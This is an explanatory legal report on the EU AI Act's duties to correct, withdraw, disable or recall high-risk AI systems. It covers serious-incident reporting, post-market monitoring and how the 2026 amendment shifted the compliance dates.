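# Corrective action and shutdown of AI systems under the EU AI Act

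## Which AI systems do these duties cover, and from when?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. The Act bans some AI practices and requires disclosure for others, such as chatbots and deepfakes. Its most detailed rules are for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring or in regulated products such as medical devices. According to an estimate from the drafting stage, which the European Commission (the EU's executive) repeats in its FAQ, 85% of AI systems face no requirements under the Act.

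When a high-risk system breaks the rules or endangers people, the Act requires companies to repair, withdraw, disable or recall it. Human overseers must be able to stop the system, and its maker must report serious incidents and investigate their causes. As of December 2026, almost none of these duties apply yet, because a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

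### A product-safety law for software

The Act takes its method from EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. Under that law, a maker checks a product against legal requirements before selling it, a step called conformity assessment. The maker then affixes the CE marking, monitors the product in use, and corrects any problems that emerge. Authorities mostly check goods that are already on sale.

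The AI Act has a counterpart for each step. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, contains the definitions. Conformity assessment demonstrates whether a high-risk system meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, which include risk management, logging and human oversight. The CE marking is the provider's own indication that the system meets them. Post-market monitoring means collecting and reviewing experience from use to spot any need "to immediately apply any necessary corrective or preventive actions".

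Who carries out the assessment depends on the system. A company that sells hiring software does its own assessment. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need assessment by an outside body, according to recital 43 (one of the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law) of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). For AI in a product that has its own safety law, the provider follows that law's procedure and adds the AI requirements to it. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The manufacturer keeps that option for a product containing AI only if it also applies standards or common specifications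 that cover all the AI requirements.

### Companies and authorities

A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells a CV-screening program to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the firm is outside the EU, the EU company that places the program on the market under the firm's name is the importer, and a reseller further along the chain is a distributor. The Act also covers foreign providers and deployers with no EU sales if their system's output is used in the EU. It does not cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems built and used solely for scientific research.

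Enforcement is mainly national. Each member state has one or more market surveillance authorities, which check systems on the market and can order corrective action. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and legally a reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission.

The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office sole charge of two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model (a model able to perform many kinds of task) where the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the system. The second is systems that are, or are part of, the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU designates under its Digital Services Act. So a national authority supervises a start-up that builds a CV screener on another company's model, while the AI Office supervises a model developer that builds the same screener on its own model. In both cases,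 a national authority supervises a bank that only uses the screener. National authorities also remain in charge of several fields, including regulated products and critical infrastructure, even where one company makes both the model and the system.

### What makes a system high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas. The National Law Review, a legal news site, gives employment and credit assessment as examples, so programs that rank job applicants or score loan applicants could both be high-risk. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls in a listed area, but it must then document that assessment and register the system. An authority that disagrees can override the exemption.

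The other way an AI system can be high-risk is through Annex I, which lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. The system must be either a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and the law must require a third party to assess the product's conformity. The amendment narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude software that only provides convenience, user assistance or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Under this test, an AI program that sets the dose in a drug pump would count as a safety component, but one that rearranges the pump's menus would not.

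Among products covered by Annex I, the duties in this report apply only to those in Section A. For products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, the Act leaves nearly everything to sector law. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B in July 2026, a change not reflected in the National Law Review's grouping of machines with toys and medical devices. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on human oversight, monitoring and incident reporting. Article 20, the Act's duty to correct, is not among the rules they must reflect, so a machine builder will have to look to machinery law for any such duty.

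AI agents, systems that act on their surroundings by calling other software, have no category of their own. The ordinary tests apply to them.

### The new dates, and why they moved

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; governance rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including transparency rules |
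| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems |

The original Act set the high-risk dates at 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I, so the delays are 16 and 12 months respectively. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Lawmakers had split the AI proposal from a larger package to meet the August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment entered into force on 27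 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III date.

Recital 40 of the European Union's amending law gives the reasons. Standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which in the lawmakers' view put effective application at risk and would have raised costs without justification. The argument from standards is the weaker one, because harmonised standards are voluntary and providers can comply without them, as the Commission reminded national governments in December 2025. Without a standard, a company loses the presumption that it conforms, and with it some legal certainty. Missing institutions are harder to work around, since a company that needs an outside assessment cannot get one until a competent body exists.

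The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once it confirmed that enough support was available, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, dropped this condition and made the two dates fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

### Do the reporting and enforcement articles already apply?

The most important articles for what follows are Article 72 on post-market monitoring, Article 73 on serious incidents and Article 79 on systems that present a risk. All three apply in law, but at present only Article 79 has much to apply to.

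Under *Article 113*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except where the article sets another date. The amendment postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of companies. Articles 72, 73 and 79 are in Chapter IX, which Article 113 does not postpone, so they apply from 2 August 2026. The law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for every remaining provision that the amendment did not postpone.

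But Articles 72 and 73 bind providers of high-risk systems, and at the moment there are none. The Commission explained why in a presentation to national officials on 15 December 2025, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *Omnibus VII* (2025). Until Section 1 applies, Article 6 does not apply either, so no system counts as high-risk. Duties elsewhere in the Act may formally apply, but they "do not yet have practical effect" because no company is subject to them.

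The Commission was discussing its proposal and used Article 86 (a right to explanations of decisions) as its example, and its slide presentation does not bind courts. Its reasoning still seems right for Articles 72 and 73, since the final law postpones the same three sections. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also supports this reading. It lists general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy as the subjects of enforcement since August 2026, and leaves out high-risk systems. So does the schedule for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, which is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III date.

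Article 79 covers any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether or not it is high-risk. An authority that suspects such a risk evaluates the system against the rules of the Act and orders corrective action if the system breaks them. It can already do this with software that infers employees' emotions at work, which the Act prohibits except for medical or safety reasons. If a CV screener marks down older applicants but breaks no prohibition or transparency rule, the authority cannot hold it to the high-risk requirements before 2 December 2027, and the provider does not have to report incidents under Article 73. Other EU law, including data protection and product safety law, applies in the meantime.

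The duty to correct, the stop control requirement and the deployer's duty to suspend use are all in the postponed sections, so they apply from the same two dates. Providers must start preparing earlier. For example, the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which a provider must have ready before it can complete a conformity assessment.

### Systems already on the market

Many systems will still be exempt after those dates. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the cut-off only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The cut-off used to be 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The table in SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* shows that it is now each category's start date, which is 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

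The exemption applies to a system's type and model. Under recital 39 of the European Union's amending law, a provider that lawfully placed one unit on the market before the cut-off may keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. A firm that sells its first CV screener in November 2027 could therefore sell the identical program to new customers in 2029 without a CE marking. Read literally, Article 111(2) also frees that firm from the duties to correct and report, because the exemption covers the whole Act except the prohibitions in Article 5.

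This exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. That incentive is weaker for systems that need frequent updates, as AI software tends to. A significant design change ends the exemption, and the provider must then meet every high-risk rule, including conformity assessment. Recital 177 of the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", the term that determines when a retrained system needs a new conformity assessment.

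Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities get a longer period to comply, but no permanent exemption. They must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system's design has not changed. The European Commission's FAQ, written before the amendment, gives 31 December 2030 instead. The Act sets that later date for a different group, the components of certain large EU-wide IT systems that were in place before 2 August 2027.

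### Where product law already protects people

Makers of Annex I products complained of having to satisfy two laws at once, and the new Article 2(13) partly addresses this. It allows the Commission to limit specific duties under the Act where a product law in Section A already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. The limit must not lower the overall level of protection. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that name the systems concerned, the duties it is limiting and the conditions. Parliament or the Council can block such an act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

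The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including the stop control in Article 14 and the duty to correct in Article 20. A maker of AI-based medical devices may therefore end up correcting faults under medical-device law alone. The power does not cover Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, or Articles 72, 73 and 79, so it does not extend to a hospital's duty to suspend a dangerous system or the manufacturer's duty to report a serious incident. It does not apply to Annex III systems unless they also qualify as high-risk through a product.

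## What obliges a company to act?

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider must act if its system breaks the Act's requirements (non-conformity), endangers people (a system presenting a risk), or has already led to certain kinds of harm (a serious incident). For non-conformity, the provider must take corrective action. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate and tell the authorities. After a serious incident, the provider must file a formal report, investigate and take corrective action.

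One fault can meet all three triggers. An emergency-call program that ranks heart attacks as minor probably fails the Act's accuracy requirement and endangers callers. If someone dies because of the error, that is also a serious incident. A missing document normally triggers only the duty to correct.

### Non-conformity

*Article 20* requires a provider to take immediate corrective action if it considers, or has reason to consider, that a high-risk system it has already supplied does not conform with the Act. The wording does not mention harm or danger. The requirements for high-risk systems include technical documentation and logging as well as accuracy and human oversight, so a gap in the documentation makes a system non-conforming even if the software works properly.

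A documentation fault matters because an authority cannot tell from the outside how a company trained and tested a model, and has to rely on the documents. The remedy can match the fault, because the Act requires only "necessary" action, "as appropriate". A provider can add a test report that is missing from the file, but if nobody ever ran the test, the provider has to run it now and may find a worse problem.

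The provider must tell its distributors about the non-conformity. Where applicable, it must also tell deployers, importers and its authorised representative in the EU. Article 20 obliges it to tell an authority only if the system also presents a risk.

A provider must act if it "considers" its system non-compliant, meaning it has reached that conclusion itself. It must also act if it "has reason to consider" the system non-compliant, which covers a provider that has the evidence but has not drawn the conclusion, such as a vendor that has not read its monthly accuracy reports. The Act does not specify how strong the evidence must be. The Commission's non-binding summary of the article refers to providers that "suspect or confirm" non-compliance, which suggests a low threshold. On a natural reading, one unsupported complaint would not meet it, but a failed internal test or a run of similar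 complaints would.

### Systems that present a risk

For the second trigger, *Article 79* takes its definition of a product presenting a risk from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Under that law, a product presents a risk if it could harm protected public interests more than is reasonable and acceptable, given its intended purpose or its normal or foreseeable use. Those interests include the environment and consumer protection, but the AI Act counts only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

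An AI system can present a risk before it has harmed anyone, but the danger must be excessive. Any program that ranks emergency calls will misjudge some of them, and that alone does not make it a system presenting a risk. *Article 3* of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a rare error that could kill may count, as may a frequent one that does less damage. A system that meets every requirement can still present a risk, and the Act has a separate procedure for such cases.

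The provider of a high-risk system must investigate and notify the authorities once it "becomes aware" of the risk. That seems to require actual knowledge, not just reason to consider that a risk exists. Read literally, the Act requires a provider that ignores warning signs of a dangerous defect to correct the system, but not to notify the authorities until someone in the company recognises the danger. The provider gains less by not looking, however, because failing to analyse its data breaches the separate duty to monitor systems in use. A report from a deployer will usually be enough to show that the provider knew.

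### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

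The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The accompanying questionnaire, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, calls the draft a working document that does not prejudge the final decision.

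The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the best available evidence of how the Commission reads the definition, because the Commission does not appear to have published a final version as of early December 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins had expected one to apply from 2 August 2026. The draft is not binding, and several of its lists of examples end in a blank. It also still treats machinery as subject to Article 73, although the July 2026 amendment changed this.

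The Act does not define "incident". The draft describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. It says companies should not distinguish strictly between the two. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. These are everyday events in software, so in practice what a provider must report depends mostly on the four outcomes.

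### "Directly or indirectly"

Many high-risk systems advise people who then make the decision. The definition covers harm that a system causes "indirectly", so a provider cannot argue that the harm falls outside it because a doctor or loan officer made the final decision. In the European Commission's examples, a physician makes a wrong diagnosis after a faulty image analysis, a bank refuses a loan because a system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable, and an employer considers only the candidates that a biased program selected.

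The draft's test is met if the harm "in its concrete form" would probably not have occurred without the incident or malfunction. The draft excludes harm from unexpected use or unexpected user errors, but includes harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A doctor who trusts a wrong result too readily has probably behaved foreseeably, since the Act warns that people tend to rely too much on AI output.

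The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a lobby group for banks, objected in its *Consultation Response* (2025) that it is confusing to combine "likely to be causal" with indirect causation without numerical criteria. The draft's wording partly resolves this, because it amounts to "more likely than not". But the European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires a report once there is a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, which could mean less than 50%, and if someone has died, a suspected link is enough.

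The outer reporting deadlines run from the moment a company "becomes aware" of a serious incident, but neither the Act nor the draft explains when that is. A hospital may know of a death weeks before anyone connects it with software. Since an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm, there is a good argument that awareness requires some knowledge of that link. A cautious provider would not rely on this argument, because an authority could count the deadline from the date of the death instead.

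### The four kinds of harm

The European Commission adapted its list of serious harms to health from guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening injuries, a hospital stay or a longer stay than planned, serious psychological disease, medical treatment needed to prevent lasting damage, and temporary impairment of a body function. A broken wrist could meet that last description, so the threshold for "serious" is fairly low.

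The threshold for critical infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The draft's examples include damage that requires physical rebuilding, the loss of patient or financial records that nobody can reliably restore, and a disabled substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that ends after a day would not qualify under this heading, however many homes it affected, but if a patient on a home ventilator died during it, the death would qualify under the first heading.

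Fundamental rights are the most disputed category. The Act uses the word "serious" in defining the other three categories, but this one covers "the infringement of obligations". The draft nevertheless limits reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit scorer that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The Commission argues that the duty concerns *serious* incidents, and that without this limit authorities would receive a flow of reports that need no action.

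That approach is sensible administratively, but it strains the text. The draft quotes a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that does require a "serious" breach of such obligations, so lawmakers could have used similar wording. A court could decide that one unlawful rejection is enough. The draft is also inconsistent, because its example of the refused loan involves a single applicant. AFME pointed out this kind of mismatch and asked for objective criteria for "large scale". BSA (2025), a software industry association, also asked for a proportionate approach to what counts as serious.

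AFME took the draft's rule on property as its model for an objective criterion. Under that rule, damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a lift that cost €200,000, that means more than €10,000 of damage. The draft also mentions cultural value and people's livelihoods. For environmental damage, it refers to factors from EU environmental crime law, such as the extent of the damage, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

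The Article 79 test does not cover harm to property or the environment. If a system destroys a warehouse without endangering anyone, the provider must report a serious incident, but the system does not "present a risk" as the Act defines it.

### Incidents that other laws already cover

Companies do not have to report every serious incident to an AI authority. In the European Commission's text, Article 73 limits the duty for medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting system for injuries and deaths. This makes the draft's imaging example much weaker, because software that analyses scans for diagnosis is normally a medical device, and its maker would report an injured patient under device law.

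Article 73 applies the same limit to Annex III systems from providers that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The European Commission concludes that this covers all Annex III systems for critical infrastructure, since EU laws on cybersecurity and on the resilience of critical services already require incident reports in those sectors. Their providers would then report only rights infringements under Article 73, for example when a program that decides where to cut power during shortages systematically picks low-income areas.

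This conclusion goes further than the article. The exemption depends on what the *provider* must report, whereas the other laws place their duties on the organisations that run essential services. A software company that sells a control program to an electricity network may have no equivalent duty. If the final guidance keeps the broad reading, an AI authority might never receive a report from the company that built the faulty program.

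Banks want an even wider exemption. AFME asks for a "report once" principle that would also cover fundamental rights, arguing that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already deals with such cases. Its own two examples weaken this argument, because the GDPR's reporting duty covers only personal data breaches. In one, a fault in a bank's data feeds leaves client records incomplete or wrong, and the credit scorer then misjudges a whole group. That might involve a personal data breach. In the other, an update to a general-purpose model makes a recruitment tool repeatedly mark down one group of candidates. This could happen without a breach, in which case the GDPR would not require a report.

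These exemptions affect only reports of serious incidents. They leave the duty to correct a non-conforming system in place.

### How monitoring is meant to detect trouble

All of these duties depend on somebody noticing a problem, so Article 72 (*Chapter IX*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to run a post-market monitoring system suited to the technology and its risks. Providers must actively collect, document and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, and use it to check that the system still meets the high-risk requirements.

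The results also help determine whether the provider has "reason to consider" that its system does not conform to the Act. A provider whose own figures show a steady fall in accuracy can hardly say it had no reason to suspect this.

Deployers hold much of the useful data. The developer of a CV screener can count how many applicants the program rejects, but only the employer knows how well the people it hired have done. The Act requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider. Article 72 refers only to data that "may be provided by deployers", so a provider that needs regular outcome data would be wise to secure it by contract. The monitoring duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police and other law enforcement bodies, so the maker of a police facial recognition system may learn less about how it fails.

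Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For example, applicants might start using chatbots to write their CVs, and a screening system might favour the chatbots' style. Neither system would have malfunctioned on its own, and testing the screening system on older CVs would miss the problem.

Automated checks do not catch every incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper adds that providers and deployers may be unable to detect harm spread thinly across many people, so finding it depends on reports from those affected. Discrimination is often spread this way. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions.

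Monitoring must follow the provider's written plan. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan and a list of what it must include by 2 February 2026. The July 2026 amendment replaced both with the guidance due in September 2027, which is to include a template. The Commission had proposed dropping the harmonised plan to give companies more flexibility.

A provider may now design its own monitoring plan, and departing from the template will not in itself break the law. But authorities lose a common checklist. If a plan omits deployer feedback, for instance, an authority will have to argue from the general wording of Article 72 that the omission matters. Makers of products covered by Section A of Annex I can add the AI elements to a monitoring plan they already have under product law, as long as protection stays equivalent. Financial institutions have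 a similar option for systems such as credit scorers.

### Five cases

The table applies the three triggers to hypothetical faults in two Annex III systems, a CV screener and a program that ranks emergency calls. It assumes that the high-risk rules already apply.

| Case | Non-conformity | System presenting a risk | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screener's accuracy falls below its documented level | Yes | Only if the errors threaten people's rights | No, unless a listed harm follows |
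| The screener's technical documentation is incomplete | Yes | No | No |
| The screener marks down one ethnic group | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes, if it has affected real applicants on a large scale |
| A dispatcher catches a wrongly ranked call in time | Probably, if the error reflects a defect | Yes, if a dangerous error is likely enough to recur | No |
| A patient dies after a wrongly ranked call | Probably, but the death alone does not prove it | Very likely | Yes, if the ranking probably contributed |

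The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider must state that level in the instructions. The provider doesn't have to act on a drop within the stated range, but must correct the system if accuracy falls below it, even if nobody has complained. In the emergency-call program, a fall below the range could also endanger lives, and the provider would then have to notify the authorities.

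Whether the discriminatory pattern counts as a serious incident depends on when it is found and how many people it has affected. If the provider finds the bias in a test before any employer has used the new version on real applicants, there is a risk to fundamental rights but no infringement yet, so there is no serious incident. If the program has already wrongly rejected hundreds of people, there is a serious incident under any interpretation. If it has wrongly rejected only one person, the Act's wording suggests that the provider should report it, but the Commission's draft suggests otherwise.

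The definition leaves out near misses. As Sidhu and colleagues observe, the Act's reporting duty applies only when harm has actually occurred. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses, without assigning blame. EU medical device law also covers incidents that might have led to a death. The argument for such rules is that a near miss reveals the same defect as an accident, before anyone is harmed. The objection is that human reviewers catch AI errors so often that authorities could not read a report on each one.

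If the wrongly ranked call points to a defect that could kill, the program presents a risk, and Article 20 obliges the provider to investigate and inform the authority once it is aware of that risk. The gap is therefore limited to near misses that the provider judges to be isolated or acceptable. The provider makes that judgement alone, and no authority sees the events behind it.

If a program ranks an emergency call too low and the patient dies, the provider must report the death if a correct ranking would probably have saved the patient, even though the dispatcher made the final decision. If an ambulance could not have arrived in time anyway, the program did not cause the death. The provider does not have to establish that the program broke a requirement before reporting, since a program that performs exactly as documented will still make some errors. After the report, Article 73 requires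 an investigation that includes a risk assessment and corrective action.

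## Who must repair, withdraw, disable or recall a system?

The provider has the main duty to repair, withdraw, disable or recall a non-conforming high-risk system. A distributor has a similar duty for systems it has sold. A deployer must stop using a system that may present a risk, but does not have to fix it. An importer must not sell a system it has doubts about, but has no duty of its own to correct one after sale. A foreign provider's representative in the EU does not have to correct anything, but must resign if the provider breaks the law.

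### The provider's four options

The European Commission's text of Article 20 requires the provider to take the "necessary" corrective actions to bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". The article does not rank these options or give a test for choosing between them. The provider chooses, although an authority can later order a stricter measure.

The word "necessary" sets a minimum. The duty concerns systems the provider has already supplied, so a provider that only stops new sales has probably not done enough if existing customers still run the faulty version. A very literal reading of the "or" in the list would allow this, but stopping new sales would do nothing about the system that triggered the duty.

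The provider can also combine these options, for example by disabling a discriminatory CV screener, repairing it over the next month and then switching it back on. A repair can be a patch, a corrected setting or a retrained model, though retraining may require a new conformity assessment. The Act has no express rule on what to do during a repair. If the fault is dangerous, the word "immediately" suggests disabling the system in the meantime, but an incomplete technical file would hardly justify that. Disabling a system can also do harm. If an emergency-call centre relies on a program to rank calls, switching it off without warning might delay more ambulances than the fault does.

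### Withdrawal, recall and disabling

Article 3 of the European Commission's text defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system deployers already have to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A provider that removes its CV screener from sale has withdrawn it. If the provider also switches the program off for existing customers, that counts as a recall, even though nobody has sent anything back.

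The general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, defines recall as only the return of a product. Someone who returns a toaster can no longer use it, but an employer could return one copy of a program and keep using another.

Recall already includes disabling, but the separate word "disable" in Article 20 is useful when a company builds a system for itself. A bank that develops its own credit scorer puts it into service without supplying it to anyone. The bank has no supply chain to withdraw the scorer from and, arguably, no deployer to recall it from, but it can disable it. For a provider with customers, the choice between "disable" and "recall" makes little difference, because the same duty to inform applies to all four options in Article 20. The Act does not mention duration for either, so disabling is not necessarily temporary, nor recall permanent.

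The difference between withdrawal and recall is unclear for systems sold by subscription. Making a system available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. If each monthly renewal counts as a new supply, a withdrawal would cut off existing customers as their subscriptions ran out. If supply happens only once, when the customer signs up, only a recall would affect them. The definitions do not settle this, so it is sensible for a provider to tell each customer exactly when access ends.

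### What the other companies must do

The table summarises Articles 22 to 24 and 26, using the amended text from Osborne Clarke.

| Company | What triggers the duty | What it must do | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Reason to consider that using the system as instructed may make it present a risk | Suspend its own use | The provider or distributor, and the authority |
| Distributor | Reason to consider, from information it has, that the system fails the technical requirements | Before sale, hold it back; after sale, correct, withdraw or recall it, or ensure that another company does | If the system presents a risk, the provider or importer and, after sale, the authorities |
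| Importer | Sufficient reason to consider that the system does not conform or is falsified | Hold it back before sale | If the system presents a risk, the provider, its representative and the authorities |
| Authorised representative | Reason to consider that the provider is breaking its obligations | End its mandate | The authority and, where applicable, the body that certifies the system |

Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, a deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that the system "may" present a risk. This is a lower threshold than the provider's duty to notify authorities, which requires awareness of the risk. The Act does not define suspension, but the word must mean that the deployer halts its own use.

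Non-conformity alone does not require a deployer to stop using a system. An employer that learns its screener's technical documentation is incomplete may keep using the program if it has no reason to suspect a risk. Public authorities, however, must not use a high-risk system if they find that it is missing from the EU database where it should be registered.

Read literally, the duty to suspend also applies only when the deployer is following the instructions. It would not cover an employer that chose executives using a tool designed to screen applicants for shop assistant jobs. The employer would still have to stop, because Article 26 separately requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions.

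After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The sentence that sets out this duty does not mention suspension, but the deployer must suspend use if it has reason to suspect a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as it will after most serious incidents. Serious damage to property alone does not count as such a risk, so this article requires the deployer to report it but not to suspend use.

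Article 26 does not specify when a deployer may resume using a suspended system. It does not require the authority's permission, so a deployer could reasonably resume once the provider has removed the risk or shown that there was none. Banks that comply with financial-services rules on internal governance automatically satisfy the duty to monitor. That exemption mentions only monitoring, which suggests that banks must still suspend a dangerous system and report it.

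**Distributors.** A distributor's duty to correct is narrower than the provider's. A distributor must act only on information it already has, so a reseller does not have to test the software. The duty also covers only the technical requirements for high-risk systems, whereas a provider must act if its system breaks any rule in the Act. Article 24 does not require the distributor to correct a system "immediately", although it does require it to inform others immediately of a risk after sale. The article also omits "disable", but this matters little because recall includes disabling.

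A reseller usually cannot repair a model that another company trained, but Article 24 allows it instead to ensure that the provider, importer or another responsible company acts. The word "ensure" suggests that asking is not enough. If the provider refuses, the reseller would have to stop selling the program and recall the copies it has sold. The definition of recall covers measures "aiming" to take a system out of service, so a clear written notice to customers is a recall measure even if some of them ignore it.

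**Importers.** Before sale, an importer must check that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment, drawn up the documentation and appointed a representative. It must hold a system back if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system does not comply, wording which suggests that it needs stronger evidence than a distributor does. After the sale, it must cooperate with any action the authorities take, but Article 23 does not require it to correct, withdraw or recall anything on its own initiative. This is odd, because a distributor, which is further from the provider, does have that duty.

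The gap is widest if an importer sells directly to employers. The Act's definition of a distributor excludes importers, so the distributor's duty does not apply to them. If the foreign provider ignores a fault, no company in the EU has to correct or recall the program until an authority intervenes. Employers must suspend it if they have reason to suspect a risk, but can keep using it if they know only that it does not conform to the Act.

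Whether a warning reaches the provider may also depend on the importer. A deployer can satisfy Article 26 by telling the distributor and the authority, and the distributor can then tell the importer instead of the provider. The importer's duty to tell the provider about a risk appears in a paragraph on checks before sale, but its wording is not limited to that stage, so it probably applies afterwards too.

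**Authorised representatives.** A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before supplying a high-risk system there. The representative keeps documents for the authorities and cooperates, on request, in any action they take to reduce a risk. If it has reason to think the provider is breaching its obligations, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the authority why.

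The representative's resignation alerts the authority but removes its local contact when it may need one. It also puts pressure on the provider, which needs a new representative to go on supplying the EU lawfully. Article 22 makes no exception for minor breaches, so on a strict reading a representative would have to resign over any non-conformity, even one the provider is already correcting. A more workable reading would reserve termination for providers that fail to correct the problem.

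### How another company becomes the provider

The duty to correct can move to another company. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it does one of three things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
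- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

A manufacturer that sells a high-risk safety component as part of its product and under its own name is the provider of that component.

A payroll company that sells another firm's CV screener under its own name becomes the provider, even if it changes nothing in the software, and has to correct faults in code it did not write. The rule is "without prejudice to" contracts that allocate the obligations differently, so the payroll company can agree with the developer that the developer will repair or recall the system. It is less clear whether an authority would have to accept that contract as a defence if the developer did nothing.

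The other two routes are harder to apply. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) is a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. It gives the example of a retailer that buys a program to screen applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses the program to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds analysis of video recordings. If the original conformity assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. It is less clear whether the retailer becomes the provider if it only extends the program to all its advertised jobs, or changes the scoring weights through settings that the vendor supplies.

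A company can also become a provider by using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool that takes in CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. It has not altered the underlying system, but its tool has a high-risk purpose. If the company instead gives all its employees a general assistant, and HR staff use it to summarise CVs before ranking candidates themselves, it is unclear whether the company becomes a provider. A low threshold for becoming a provider would give many ordinary users a duty to correct systems they cannot repair, while a high threshold could allow software to influence hiring decisions without any company having that duty.

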